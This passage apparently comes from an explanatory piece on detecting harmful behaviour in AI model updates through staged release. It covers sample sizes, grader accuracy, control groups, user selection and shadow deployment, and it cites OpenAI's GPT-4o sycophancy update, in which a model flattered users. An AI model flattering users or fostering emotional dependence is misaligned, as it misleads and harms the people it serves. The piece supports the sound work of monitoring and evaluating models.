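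| Share of traffic | Time to collect 299,572 turns | Harmful replies per day of delay, at the limit | At ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 7 hours | 10 | 100 |
| 100% | 43 minutes | 100 | 1,000 |

Grading is still a problem with real traffic. If the grader catches 80% of failures, the developer needs 374,000 turns without a confirmed failure, or almost four days at 1% of traffic. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, reviewers have about 100 false flags to read each day. A small release also doesn't help if nobody grades for the behaviour. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was itself a small release to real users.

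To find out whether the rate has risen, the developer should run the previous version on another random group at the same time, so that changes in what people ask affect both groups equally. If the previous version never shows the behaviour and the updated one shows it in 1 of every 100,000 turns, the developer needs about a week with 1% of traffic in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the regression. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 20 days, or two days with 10% of traffic in each group. Three days may also be too short because they can miss the weekend and will miss harms that develop over weeks, such as emotional dependence.

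How the developer selects users also affects the result. OpenAI proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase after the sycophancy update, but volunteers may use a model differently from other users, so the zero-failure bound would apply only to people like them. A random sample of users avoids this problem, though each person's turns can still resemble one another. If all the harmful replies go to 1% of users, the number of users in the trial matters more than the number of turns.

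Staged release is unsuitable for harms so severe that even one case is unacceptable. For these, the developer can run the updated version on current messages without showing users its replies or letting it act. However, the developer again faces the difficulty of simulating tools and cannot see how a conversation would have continued.
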